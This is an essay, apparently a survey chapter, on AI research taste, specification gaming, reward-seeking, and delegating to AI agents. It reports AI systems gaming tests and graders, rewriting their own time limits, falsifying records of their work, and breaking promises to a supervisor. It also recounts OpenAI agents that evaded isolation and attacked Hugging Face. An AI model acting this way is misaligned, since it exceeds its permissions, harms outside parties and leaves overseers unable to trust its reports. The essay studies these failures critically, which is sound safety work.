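Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their differences in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues also dropped pairs of proposals with similar scores, which left 92 comparisons on which they estimate that people agree 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of these, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it may have done little better than guessing. It matched 69% when the two proposals addressed different questions, which is closer to a choice between questions,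 but there were only 74 such pairs.

A question's importance also depends on what people need. Bisht and colleagues return to the example of solid electrolytes for batteries. The program MatterGen can propose materials that meet whatever requirement its user specifies, but the user has to decide whether the most urgent problem is how well the material conducts, how stable it is where it touches other parts of the battery, or whether a factory can make it in bulk.

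Bisht and colleagues say this kind of judgement is hard to specify formally. That is probably true, but some people choose good questions without being able to write down a formula for them. A model given enough material about why batteries fail in factories might also choose sensibly. The people who need the batteries would still judge whether it had chosen well.

### Choosing experiments when the question is fixed

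Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by giving a model the question and measuring how well it investigates. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but it tests only experiment design and interpretation.

The benchmark has eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The model under test acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Every model uses the same coding agent, so a model gains no advantage from being better at programming. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful processor.

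Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, at least two for each task, and took the best human attempt as the standard. They then compared how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score $s$, which is the final score of whichever did worse:

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{hours the expert needed to reach } s}{\text{hours the model needed to reach } s}$$

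If an expert takes 40 hours and the model matches that result in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, so its score comes from the other seven. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay.

This is good evidence that a model can now choose experiments more efficiently than strong human researchers. However, the model was given the question and the standard of success. It could also check how each attempt scored on practice data, which few researchers can do when deciding what to study.

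Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks. The multiplier for an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance because there were so few tasks, and no human expert attempted the harder version, so people might have done worse too. But the model had to work out what counted as progress, which is part of choosing a question, and it seems to have done this poorly.

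The submissions were not very inventive. A model classified 540 of them by how they related to published work, and found none with a major component that was missing from the literature. The human experts' submissions contained no such component either. Most of the experts had combined known methods, and 8% had substantially changed one. The tasks may not have required a new idea.

In a related test, Anthropic used difficult points in real research sessions where somebody had to choose the next step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Choosing a next step is a little like choosing a small question, but the researcher had already chosen the session's topic.

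### Better studies of less interesting questions

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) let models choose the question as well. The adviser in the title is Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics who taught Hall and often wrote papers with him. Hall and Myers's test, SnyderBench, compares Snyder's published work with proposals from 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2.

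Each model read summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste, then wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. More than 260 of the proposals were usable. Graders compared a model's proposal with a condensed version of a Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. Some graders were AI models and others were PhD candidates who didn't know Snyder's work well. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which study would teach people more about something important if nobody yet knew the answer.

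GPT-4 beat Snyder on design only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, even though the two groups might differ in many other ways. From January 2026, almost every new frontier model did better than Snyder on design. These models looked for *natural experiments*, in which circumstances happen to split similar people or places into groups that a researcher can compare.

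For most models, graders still preferred Snyder's question. They often found the model's question substantially less valuable, even when they preferred the model's design.

The comparison is unfair in both directions. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, so the models could use methods that were less common when he wrote them. A published study also has to work with data that exist, while a proposal may run into trouble when somebody tries it, as many AI ideas did in the Stanford experiments. On the other hand, Hall and Myers used Snyder's highly cited papers, whose questions had turned out well, and nobody had picked out the models' best proposals in the same way. Snyder might have done worse if he had submitted the first 15 ideas he thought of.

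Using one scholar, Snyder, as the standard is also odd. Hall and Myers chose him because they know his kind of research, and they doubted that any single measure could cover a subject that includes surveys, history and law. But a model that stays close to 22 of his papers is working in an area where he has already asked many of the good questions. A model that was better at choosing questions might have ignored the examples and proposed something else, and a test built around Snyder could easily miss that it was better.

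A more basic problem is that the human graders did not consistently agree on the quality of the questions. Hall and Myers wonder whether a question's quality is a "relational good", something people value because a person made it. They don't know, and the blind grading makes this hard to test because the graders weren't told who wrote what. If the disagreement reflects real differences in what people care about, neither a model nor a political scientist can learn to please every grader. We can be fairly confident that the newest models design good studies, but much less confident that their questions are bad.

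### When many agents choose the same project

A good project can become a poor choice if everyone else chooses it too. Suppose one project is worth 10 and another is worth 8, and a second agent on the same project adds nothing. Two agents produce 10 if they both choose the better project and 18 if they split up. If each tosses a coin, they produce 13.5 on average. The pair therefore does better choosing at random than both choosing the best project, although an agent working alone would do worse that way.

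The research group Averroes Labs found that AI agents do crowd together in this way. It let 120 agents each choose an AI safety project. As Fantl (2026), in *Dear autonomous researcher*, reports, their choices were as crowded as if they had spread evenly over about 60 projects. The group's remedy was a weighted random draw:

1. The agent divides the field into five to ten options and lists two or three example projects under each.
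2. It gives each option a weight according to how much promising work the option contains.
3. It draws one option with a real random number generator, because models are bad at picking randomly in their heads.
4. It repeats the process within that option until it reaches a single question that it could start to test.

With this method, the 120 agents chose the same project about as rarely as if each had picked at random from about 890 equally popular projects. If agents pick at random from $N$ such projects, any two of them choose the same one with probability $1/N$. Among the 7,140 possible pairs of agents, that gives about 119 matching pairs when $N$ is 60 and about eight when $N$ is 890.

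The improvement came from the draw, since agents that listed their options and then took their favourite were not clearly more spread out than agents with no help. But Averroes Labs could not measure how much worse the drawn projects were than the agents' first choices. The group thinks that in a crowded field the added spread is usually worth the loss in quality. This is plausible, but confirming it would require knowing what the projects were worth. According to Fantl, people spread out far more than agents do without any such method.

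Fantl's team also wrote a web page recommending the draw and tested about 50 versions of it on some 5,300 agents that were searching for a research direction. One change of title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that followed the method from 4 in 20 to 15 in 16. Direct orders worked badly, and OpenAI's agents often objected that a web page had no authority over their task. An agent may therefore appear to have chosen its project alone even though the title of someone else's web page influenced how it chose.

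Models that all read the same paper produced hypotheses with little variety, so it is not surprising that they also converge on projects. Letting agents see how the others are doing can make this worse. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a 12-week experiment in which agents run by 35 laboratories shared papers and reviewed one another's work. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring.

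People chose the research topics in that experiment, and the agents' studies of them mostly diagnosed problems. In one subject, 20% of 125 agent studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. The human papers had all passed review at major conferences, so the real gap is probably smaller. In a broader comparison, two AI models rated ordinary human preprints only slightly higher than the agents' work for novelty and significance.

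Human scientists may also concentrate on fewer topics when they use AI. Bisht and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues of 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who didn't. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics scientists studied collectively and a 22% fall in their engagement with one another's work.

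Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, so AI need not have caused the whole difference in output. The narrowing is easier to explain, because AI works best where data are plentiful and there is an obvious number to improve, which gives scientists a reason to move towards such questions. Bisht and colleagues connect this with the *McNamara fallacy*, the habit of measuring what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant. AI seems to have influenced which questions these scientists chose, even though they were choosing for themselves.

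### What it means for Claude to lead research

Anthropic's own figures might suggest that AI systems now choose more of the questions than this. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published in September 2026, estimated that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

"Led" has a narrower meaning here than it would for a human head of research. Anthropic took the term from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which rates AI's role in each research task from 0 (adds nothing) to 5 (works with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results.

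A person normally makes the request before Claude starts to lead. An employee might ask it to find out why a training run is failing. Claude could then do nearly all the work and count as leading it. By the same definition, a graduate student who carried out a supervisor's project with occasional advice would be leading the research.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic made the estimate. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

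Using one Claude model to grade another's role is a weakness, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its data. The rise from under 1% to 26% may also overstate the change, because a task counts only once it moves from level 3 to level 4. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all up to it.

Epoch AI's list includes some decisions that need taste, such as whether to scale up a particular training method. A single percentage combines these decisions with jobs like watching a training run for faults, so separate ratings for them would be much better evidence of how well AI systems choose questions.

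### How much of the choice has passed to machines

Large questions contain smaller ones, and people have handed many more of the small ones to AI systems. In AI research, models now routinely decide which experiment to run next, and the best model does this more efficiently than experts on TasteVal's tasks.

AI systems have only partly taken over higher-level choices, such as which project to pursue. Agents told to do useful research in a broad field can pick a project, as the Averroes agents did, but they tend to pick the same ones. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also concludes that open-ended research is still challenging for frontier agents, though it calls the finding tentative and acknowledges that its researchers' known views on superintelligence could have influenced them.

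At the top, people still decide which field to work in, which disease to study and what the computing budget is for. This is partly because they haven't offered machines the choice. Nothing technical prevents a company from telling an agent to spend a million dollars on whatever it considers most important, and the agent would certainly come back with a question. The company would then have trouble telling whether it was a good one.

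People may also leave more of the choice of questions to AI systems without deciding to. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that human attention had become the bottleneck there. By August, agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Hiring managers now put more emphasis on judgement. But an employee who reads only part of an agent's output will miss some of the questions it raised or dropped, and the agent's choices about those will stand.

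## Why inventive systems also find unwanted solutions

An agent may meet its stated goal in a way that the people who set it did not want, which is called *specification gaming* or reward hacking. If nobody reads all of the agent's output, this may go unnoticed. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They rewarded it for its score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

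Nobody had suggested the lagoon. The program found it much as AlphaGo found move 37, by trying things and repeating what scored well. There is an argument that we should expect this:

1. A specification, meaning the goal and limits as actually given to a system, leaves out some of what people want.
2. A wider search reaches options that the specification's authors never considered.
3. Some of those options score well and violate what the authors left out.
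4. The search that finds new ideas therefore also finds unwanted ones.

If the argument is right, engineers cannot treat unwanted solutions as a separate defect and remove them while leaving the system's inventiveness alone.

### A budget of ten

Suppose engineers have a budget of 10 to divide between a machine's speed $s$ and its safety margin $m$, so $s+m=10$. The machine's true value is $s\times m$, because a fast machine that breaks at once and a safe one that doesn't move are both worthless. The engineers ask a program for the best design but reward it only for speed.

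| Speed | Safety margin | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody in this industry has built a machine with a speed above 7. A search limited to customary designs therefore picks 7, which gives a value of 21, close to the best possible 25. An unrestricted search picks 10, which gives a value of 0. Both searches follow the same instruction. Because the industry had always kept speeds low enough to preserve the safety margin, the engineers had no reason to notice that they had left it out of their specification.

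Rewarding speed works at first. If the current machine has a speed of 2, a program that raises the speed step by step increases the machine's true value from 16 to 25 before further increases lower it. An engineer who checked only the first few designs would conclude that the reward was good.

A wide search does no damage if the specification is complete. If the engineers had rewarded $s\times m$, the unrestricted search would have picked a speed of 5. An incomplete specification can also be harmless. If the true value were $s+m$, the program would still cut the safety margin to zero, but the value would be 10 whatever it did. The argument holds only when the specification omits something people cannot easily do without.

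### When leaving something out is costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a general version of this problem. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person can include only some of the attributes in the machine's goal, and the machine raises its score on those as far as it can.

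They prove that if the world settles into a final state $s^*$, every attribute $k$ that the goal omits ends at its lowest possible level, $b_k$:

$$s^*_k=b_k$$

The proof is by contradiction. If the machine had finished optimizing while an omitted attribute was still above its minimum, it could lower that attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on one included in the score. That would raise the score, so the machine could not have finished. In the budget example, the omitted attribute is the safety margin, which falls to zero.

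Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this result alone need not be bad for the person. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The overall value is the sum of these four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement quality.

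Suppose the two rewarded attributes start at 1 each and diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources, the total can rise to 20, when all four are at 5. If diversity and well-being then fall to their minimum of zero, the rewarded attributes reach about 7.1 each, for a total of about 14.1. Users are then worse off than at the start, though not catastrophically.

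A second theorem states when the loss has no limit. Let $U(s)$ be the true value of a state and let $C(s)\le 0$ express the limit on resources. The condition is that for every level of value $u$, the set

$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \text{ and } U(s)\ge u\}$$

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, gains in some attributes cannot go on making up for ever larger losses in another. When this holds, pursuing any incomplete goal eventually pushes the true value below any level one cares to name, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

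The theorems depend on assumptions that real projects only partly meet. They assume that the attributes compete for resources, but a lighter car may be both faster and cheaper to run, so a designer who rewards only speed may also get some of the economy. They also assume that the machine pushes its score as high as possible, whereas real searches run out of time or money. In the budget example, a search that stopped at a speed of 7 would do no worse than custom. Finally, the goal has to stay fixed, but people who see the safety margin shrinking can change it. The theorems show in which direction an incomplete goal pushes a system, but not how far a given system will go.

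### Goals that look complete

The claim that specifications leave things out seems weakest in mathematics. In the cap set problem, for example, mathematicians want only the largest possible set of points with no three on a line.

FunSearch, the program that found the record cap set in eight dimensions, also produced programs that exploited flaws in their scoring. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that on some problems these programs confused the scoring code by producing the wrong type of output. In one case they found where the computer had stored the correct answer and changed it so that it was easier to match. The mathematical goal was fully specified, but the scoring code is also part of the specification, and it had gaps. Programmers rarely think to forbid a candidate program from changing the stored answer.

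Systems can also find unwanted solutions when people judge the results. In a 2017 experiment, people watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and judged whether it had grasped an object. The system learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so the hand only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the judges see depth.

Language models may fill the gaps in a specification themselves. A program given only its score has no way to detect that a boat race has a finish line, but a language model is trained on text about thousands of races. However, a system can have information about what people want and still do something else.

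### Twenty-six cases

*AI Finds A Way*, a collection by Dharna and colleagues, contains 26 stories of AI systems that surprised their makers, drawn from the work of more than 100 researchers. Scientists told 16 of them for the first time. The rest come from interviews and publications, and the collectors sometimes asked the original researchers for details. The collectors mostly left out staged tests of whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone, because they wanted behaviour that surprised people who were studying something else. Some of the surprises were welcome, such as move 37 and Melvin's quantum experiments.

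Dharna and colleagues group unwanted solutions by cause. Sometimes the score is flawed, so a system can obey all the rules and earn points without achieving what the researchers wanted. In other cases the score is reasonable, but the environment has a bug or lacks a limit that nobody thought to add.

Researchers who trained agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II found that the agents exploited flaws in both the score and the environment. The agents earned points for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. Instead of finishing these units off, the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again. In other experiments, the agents learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units, and the game's fairly good built-in AI took over and fought for them. Because the rewards were rising, the researchers thought training was going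 well until they watched the battles.

Three of the cases deserve more detail, because each tests a different part of the argument.

**An imaginary Oracle.** NetHack is a 1987 game in which the player explores a dungeon. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives between the fourth and ninth levels. They used a language model's assessments of progress to encourage the agent to explore. The agent succeeded 40% of the time at a task where most earlier methods had failed.

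The researchers reviewed the agent's play and found that it never went down to the Oracle's level. It stayed on the first level, hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, and ate it. Eating the mold makes the character hallucinate, so every monster keeps changing its appearance. Often a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the scoring code recorded a success. Earlier programs had not found this trick, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more deeply. This is what we would expect from the argument about wider search, although it is only one comparison.

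A tokamak is a fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold very hot gas, or plasma, in place. Martin Riedmiller and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a controller for a tokamak in Switzerland, where physicists had spent years perfecting their own controller. The new one amazed the physicists by keeping the plasma stable for two seconds, but it did so partly with coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine.

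The physicists agreed that the controller's strategy was new but asked the team not to use it again in case something broke. No engineer would have tried it, so nobody had thought to rule it out. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it successfully. This case supports the argument especially well because the new idea was also the unwanted solution.

The 2024 version of The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers, had two hours for each run of its experiments. When one set of experiments took too long, it edited the code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. In another run, it added a command that made the script launch a new copy of itself, and each copy launched another until the process crashed.

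Here the researchers had set a limit but had not stopped the system from rewriting it. The system had permission to change code because it could not have run original experiments otherwise. The researchers found its attempts to change the limit easy to spot and fix. Jeff Clune worked on both The AI Scientist and the collection, so the case comes from someone who knew the system well but also chose to include it.

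A more capable system may find more loopholes, but it also finds more legitimate ways to score, and sometimes these earn larger rewards. OpenAI trained an agent to play Minecraft, a game in which players make tools and use them to make better ones. The agent learned to exploit a glitch that put an item it hadn't made into its inventory, and the scoring code rewarded it anyway. A version first trained on videos of the opening minutes of human games didn't learn to do this. It could already make real tools, which led to larger rewards later on, while the fake ones didn't lead to any further rewards.

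Anecdotes cannot show how often specification gaming happens, because nobody has counted the projects in which it could have occurred. Twenty cases would be 2% of 1,000 projects but only 0.002% of a million. People also retell surprising stories and forget the many runs in which a program behaved as expected. On the other hand, the StarCraft and NetHack agents looked successful until somebody examined their behaviour, so researchers elsewhere have probably reported some gamed results as successes. We therefore can't tell whether the stories make gaming look more or less common than it is. They do show that it can happen in many kinds of system, including ones built by experts who knew about the problem.

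### Models that side with the grader

Developers train a language model with a *grader*, an automated process that scores the model's answers. The model might learn to do what its users and developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Models of these two kinds behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users and developers want, so ordinary tests cannot tell them apart.

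*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether a model is *reward-seeking* by changing what it believes. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If the copies behave differently, and each does what its grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking.

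The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's. When documents in early trials described only one authority's preference, models tended to assume that the others shared it, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to please users.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a particular tool, but then needs that tool to complete its coding task. Højmark and colleagues ran this test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from the same reinforcement learning run. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

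| Version | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the documents said the grader wanted the task finished, the odds of breaking the promise (the chance of breaking it divided by the chance of keeping it) were about twice as high for the early version and about 68 times as high for the late version. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, the late version breaks the promise even though its reasoning mentions that the leadership treats broken commitments as failures. The same reasoning includes a prediction that the grader would fail an honest answer.

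Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and some invented European laws. The results changed much less when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, which makes it less likely that the late version had simply become better at absorbing documents.

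The evidence is still narrow, because it comes from one training run without safety training and mostly from short coding tasks. On two of the four main coding tests, the growth was smaller and the results were mixed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a result would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the model was not reward-seeking or that the documents had not worked. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

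### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A possible explanation is that working out what the grader rewards is useful in every task. Suppose a training run has 1,000 rounds spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works in only one kind can help in at most 100 rounds, while studying the grader can help in all 1,000. With 500 kinds of task, the trick can help in at most two rounds, but studying the grader can still help in all of them.

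The blog post *Physics of RL* turns this reasoning into a simple mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework for why traits spread during training. The goal is to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments like this one with numbers.

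Training on varied tasks doesn't by itself explain why a model would become reward-seeking instead of helpful, because sincerely trying to do what the user asked also works across many tasks. When the grader makes a mistake, however, a helpful model loses points and a reward-seeking one does not, so each mistake pushes training a little further towards reward-seeking. If graders never made mistakes, training would reward both equally.

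Højmark and colleagues' results fit this account. They tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks that were easy to pass by editing the tests. On one measure of programming style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit them.

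Reward-seeking need not spread, however. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses ideas from population genetics to predict which behaviours will grow during reinforcement learning, based on how common a behaviour is beforehand and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. A related equation, with its constant fitted on a single run, predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. Changes to the reward also predicted how much misbehaviour would decrease. Reinforcement learning can remove a bad habit as well as spread it, if developers notice the habit and manage to score it correctly.

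### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company with a platform for sharing AI models. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

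On 8 July OpenAI began testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. Each had to retrieve a piece of data by exploiting a particular weakness in a practice target. Some tasks were impossible because the weakness could not be exploited, but the test's makers had not realised this. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but several, mostly ones with impossible tasks, discovered that they could leave messages for others. About 1,200 agents eventually used the resulting message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

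Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the required data without doing the tasks. They expected the scoring system to read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for a way to fool it. One agent organised much of this effort and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked their own scores by running experiments to get information for the group. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of these projects. According to METR, their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

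As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to defeat. The agents could have passed by submitting the data they already had. So a mistaken belief about the grader led hundreds of agents to attack a company that had nothing to do with their tasks.

People chose the goal and asked the agents to hack the practice target, but nobody asked them to contact each other, investigate the scoring system or attack an outside company. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

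The impossible tasks made gaming much more likely. Ordinary tasks have some high-scoring solutions that people want, but impossible tasks have only unwanted ones, so a search that continues until it succeeds can succeed only by cheating. OpenAI describes one of the models involved, an internal model, as "highly persistent". Persistence helped Claude find its theorem about the zeta function after 650 failed ideas, but it is much less desirable when an agent should report that its task cannot be done.

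METR's account has limits. The investigators had more than 1,000 very long records to examine and gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure.

### Whether the agents went rogue

In *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*, the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026) points out that the AI agents were taking a test of their ability to hack, and that OpenAI had relaxed some of their usual restrictions to see what they could do. He objects that the models "had not spontaneously developed a political agenda". Describing them as "going rogue" would be misleading, because the phrase suggests that they had turned against the people who ran them. On his view, the agents did what their training and instructions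 had prepared them to do, and the fault lies with the people who designed the test.

Brinsa is right about the motive, as far as anyone can tell. METR's evidence suggests the agents were trying to get a passing score, the goal OpenAI gave them. Because the restrictions were relaxed, we can't assume the products OpenAI sells would have behaved the same way.

Specification gaming does not require a system to have its own agenda, and the boat in the lagoon had none. The attack compromised Hugging Face's systems just as much as it would have if the agents had been hostile to the company. METR quotes agents that recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway. Given the same kind of information, at least one agent decided that the activity was malicious and refused to take part, according to the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning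 and collaboration*. These agents could therefore refuse, and the instructions did not force the others to attack.

The word "rogue" misleads readers about why the agents acted, and "following instructions" about what they did. The second mistake may be more dangerous because it suggests that a more secure test environment would have solved the problem. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a "major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one we get.

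The studies of reward-seeking offer a plausible reason why so many agents gave more weight to the scoring system than to the limits of their task. METR's account doesn't prove this explanation, because the investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If they did, other models from the same runs may have learned the same behaviour but not yet been in a situation that prompts it.

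## The dangers of delegating open-ended choices

People have long had trouble writing complete instructions for one another. When an owner hires a manager or a patient consults a doctor, one person (the *principal*) leaves decisions to another (the *agent*), who may know more and may want something different. Economists call this a *principal–agent problem*. They usually study it between people, but it also arises when the agent is an AI system.

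*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises Jensen and Meckling's classic 1976 account of delegation. They divided its cost into three parts: what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on proving its reliability, and the *residual loss*, which is the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from the ones the principal would have made. More monitoring reduces the residual loss, but a principal who monitored everything would save little effort by delegating.

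### What the instructions leave out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a machine's goal to a contract with gaps. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People leave gaps because they cannot foresee every case, and because covering the cases they do foresee would take too long. Designers leave gaps in a machine's goals for much the same reasons.

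In one example, a worker earns a fee for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but law, custom, her reputation and her conscience lead her to walk around it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over.

That was a fair description of robots in 2018. A current language model would probably steer around the vase, but the Hugging Face attack showed that a model may recognise a limit and still ignore it. When the instructions don't cover a choice, tendencies the system acquired in training determine what it does, and nobody has a complete list of those tendencies.

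Training determines the choices that an AI system's instructions leave open, and this matters more when those choices are open-ended. Suppose a loan program and a research agent each make 100 choices, and instructions determine 98 of the program's and 20 of the agent's. Training then determines two choices for the program and 80 for the agent. The program's two are also easier to check, because the bank knows that every answer must be yes or no and can later see which borrowers repaid. The agent's principal has neither of these checks and may not recognise a bad choice even after seeing it.

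Having people make the final decision does not entirely remove the danger of delegating open-ended choices. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. If a system considers 50 business strategies and presents three, the managers who pick one have formal authority, but the system has already rejected the other 47, perhaps including the one they would have liked best.

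### How a machine differs from an employee

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that an AI agent has no interests of its own, so delegating to one avoids self-interest, the usual problem with human agents, but leaves two others. First, the written goal is incomplete, so an agent told to resolve customers' complaints quickly may close them without resolving them. Second, the agent acts on information that whoever delegated the task never sees, such as a seller's web page.

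*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) is less reassuring. It treats a mismatch between an AI agent's goals and its principal's as equivalent to a human conflict of interest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an intermediate view. They argue that a machine and its designer share a goal in principle, but once the machine pursues a stated goal that differs from the designer's real one, each can gain at the other's expense. The reward-seeking in the late version of OpenAI's o3 fits this description.

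Some lessons from managing people also apply to AI systems. Economists have shown that rewarding the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest, so a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them for test scores. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the developers of a self-driving car may likewise need to limit the reward for speed, because considerate driving is harder to score. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that buyers of AI agents, like employers hiring staff, know little about an agent's competence beforehand and may struggle to check its work afterwards. The threat of dismissal, disgrace or prison helps keep human agents honest, but it has no obvious equivalent for a program.

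How closely must a delegate's values match the principal's? Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give a mathematical answer. Let $u$ measure how much the principal values an outcome, and let $B(\mathcal{A})$ be the option the agent would pick from a set $\mathcal{A}$. The principal should be willing to delegate every decision if, for every set $\mathcal{A}$ and every option $a$ in it,

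$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(B(\mathcal{A}))\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[u(a)\big]$$

where the expectations use the principal's own beliefs. Herrmann and colleagues prove that this requires near-perfect agreement. Roughly, if the two would still rank some pair of options differently after the principal had learned everything the agent believes and values, then a decision between exactly those two options would go better without the agent.

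Delegating one kind of decision is much less demanding than delegating every kind. A financial adviser who earns a client 7% and keeps 1% is a good choice for someone who would earn 4% alone, even though the client would prefer not to pay the fee. Open-ended choices are closer to delegating everything, because nobody can say beforehand which options the agent will face. A capable agent may also get into situations that no person would have reached, and these can be better or worse than the familiar ones. Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties choose with perfect consistency, which neither people nor language models do. They expect broad delegation to be even more difficult with real systems, which are harder to understand.

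### When reviewers approve what they have not checked

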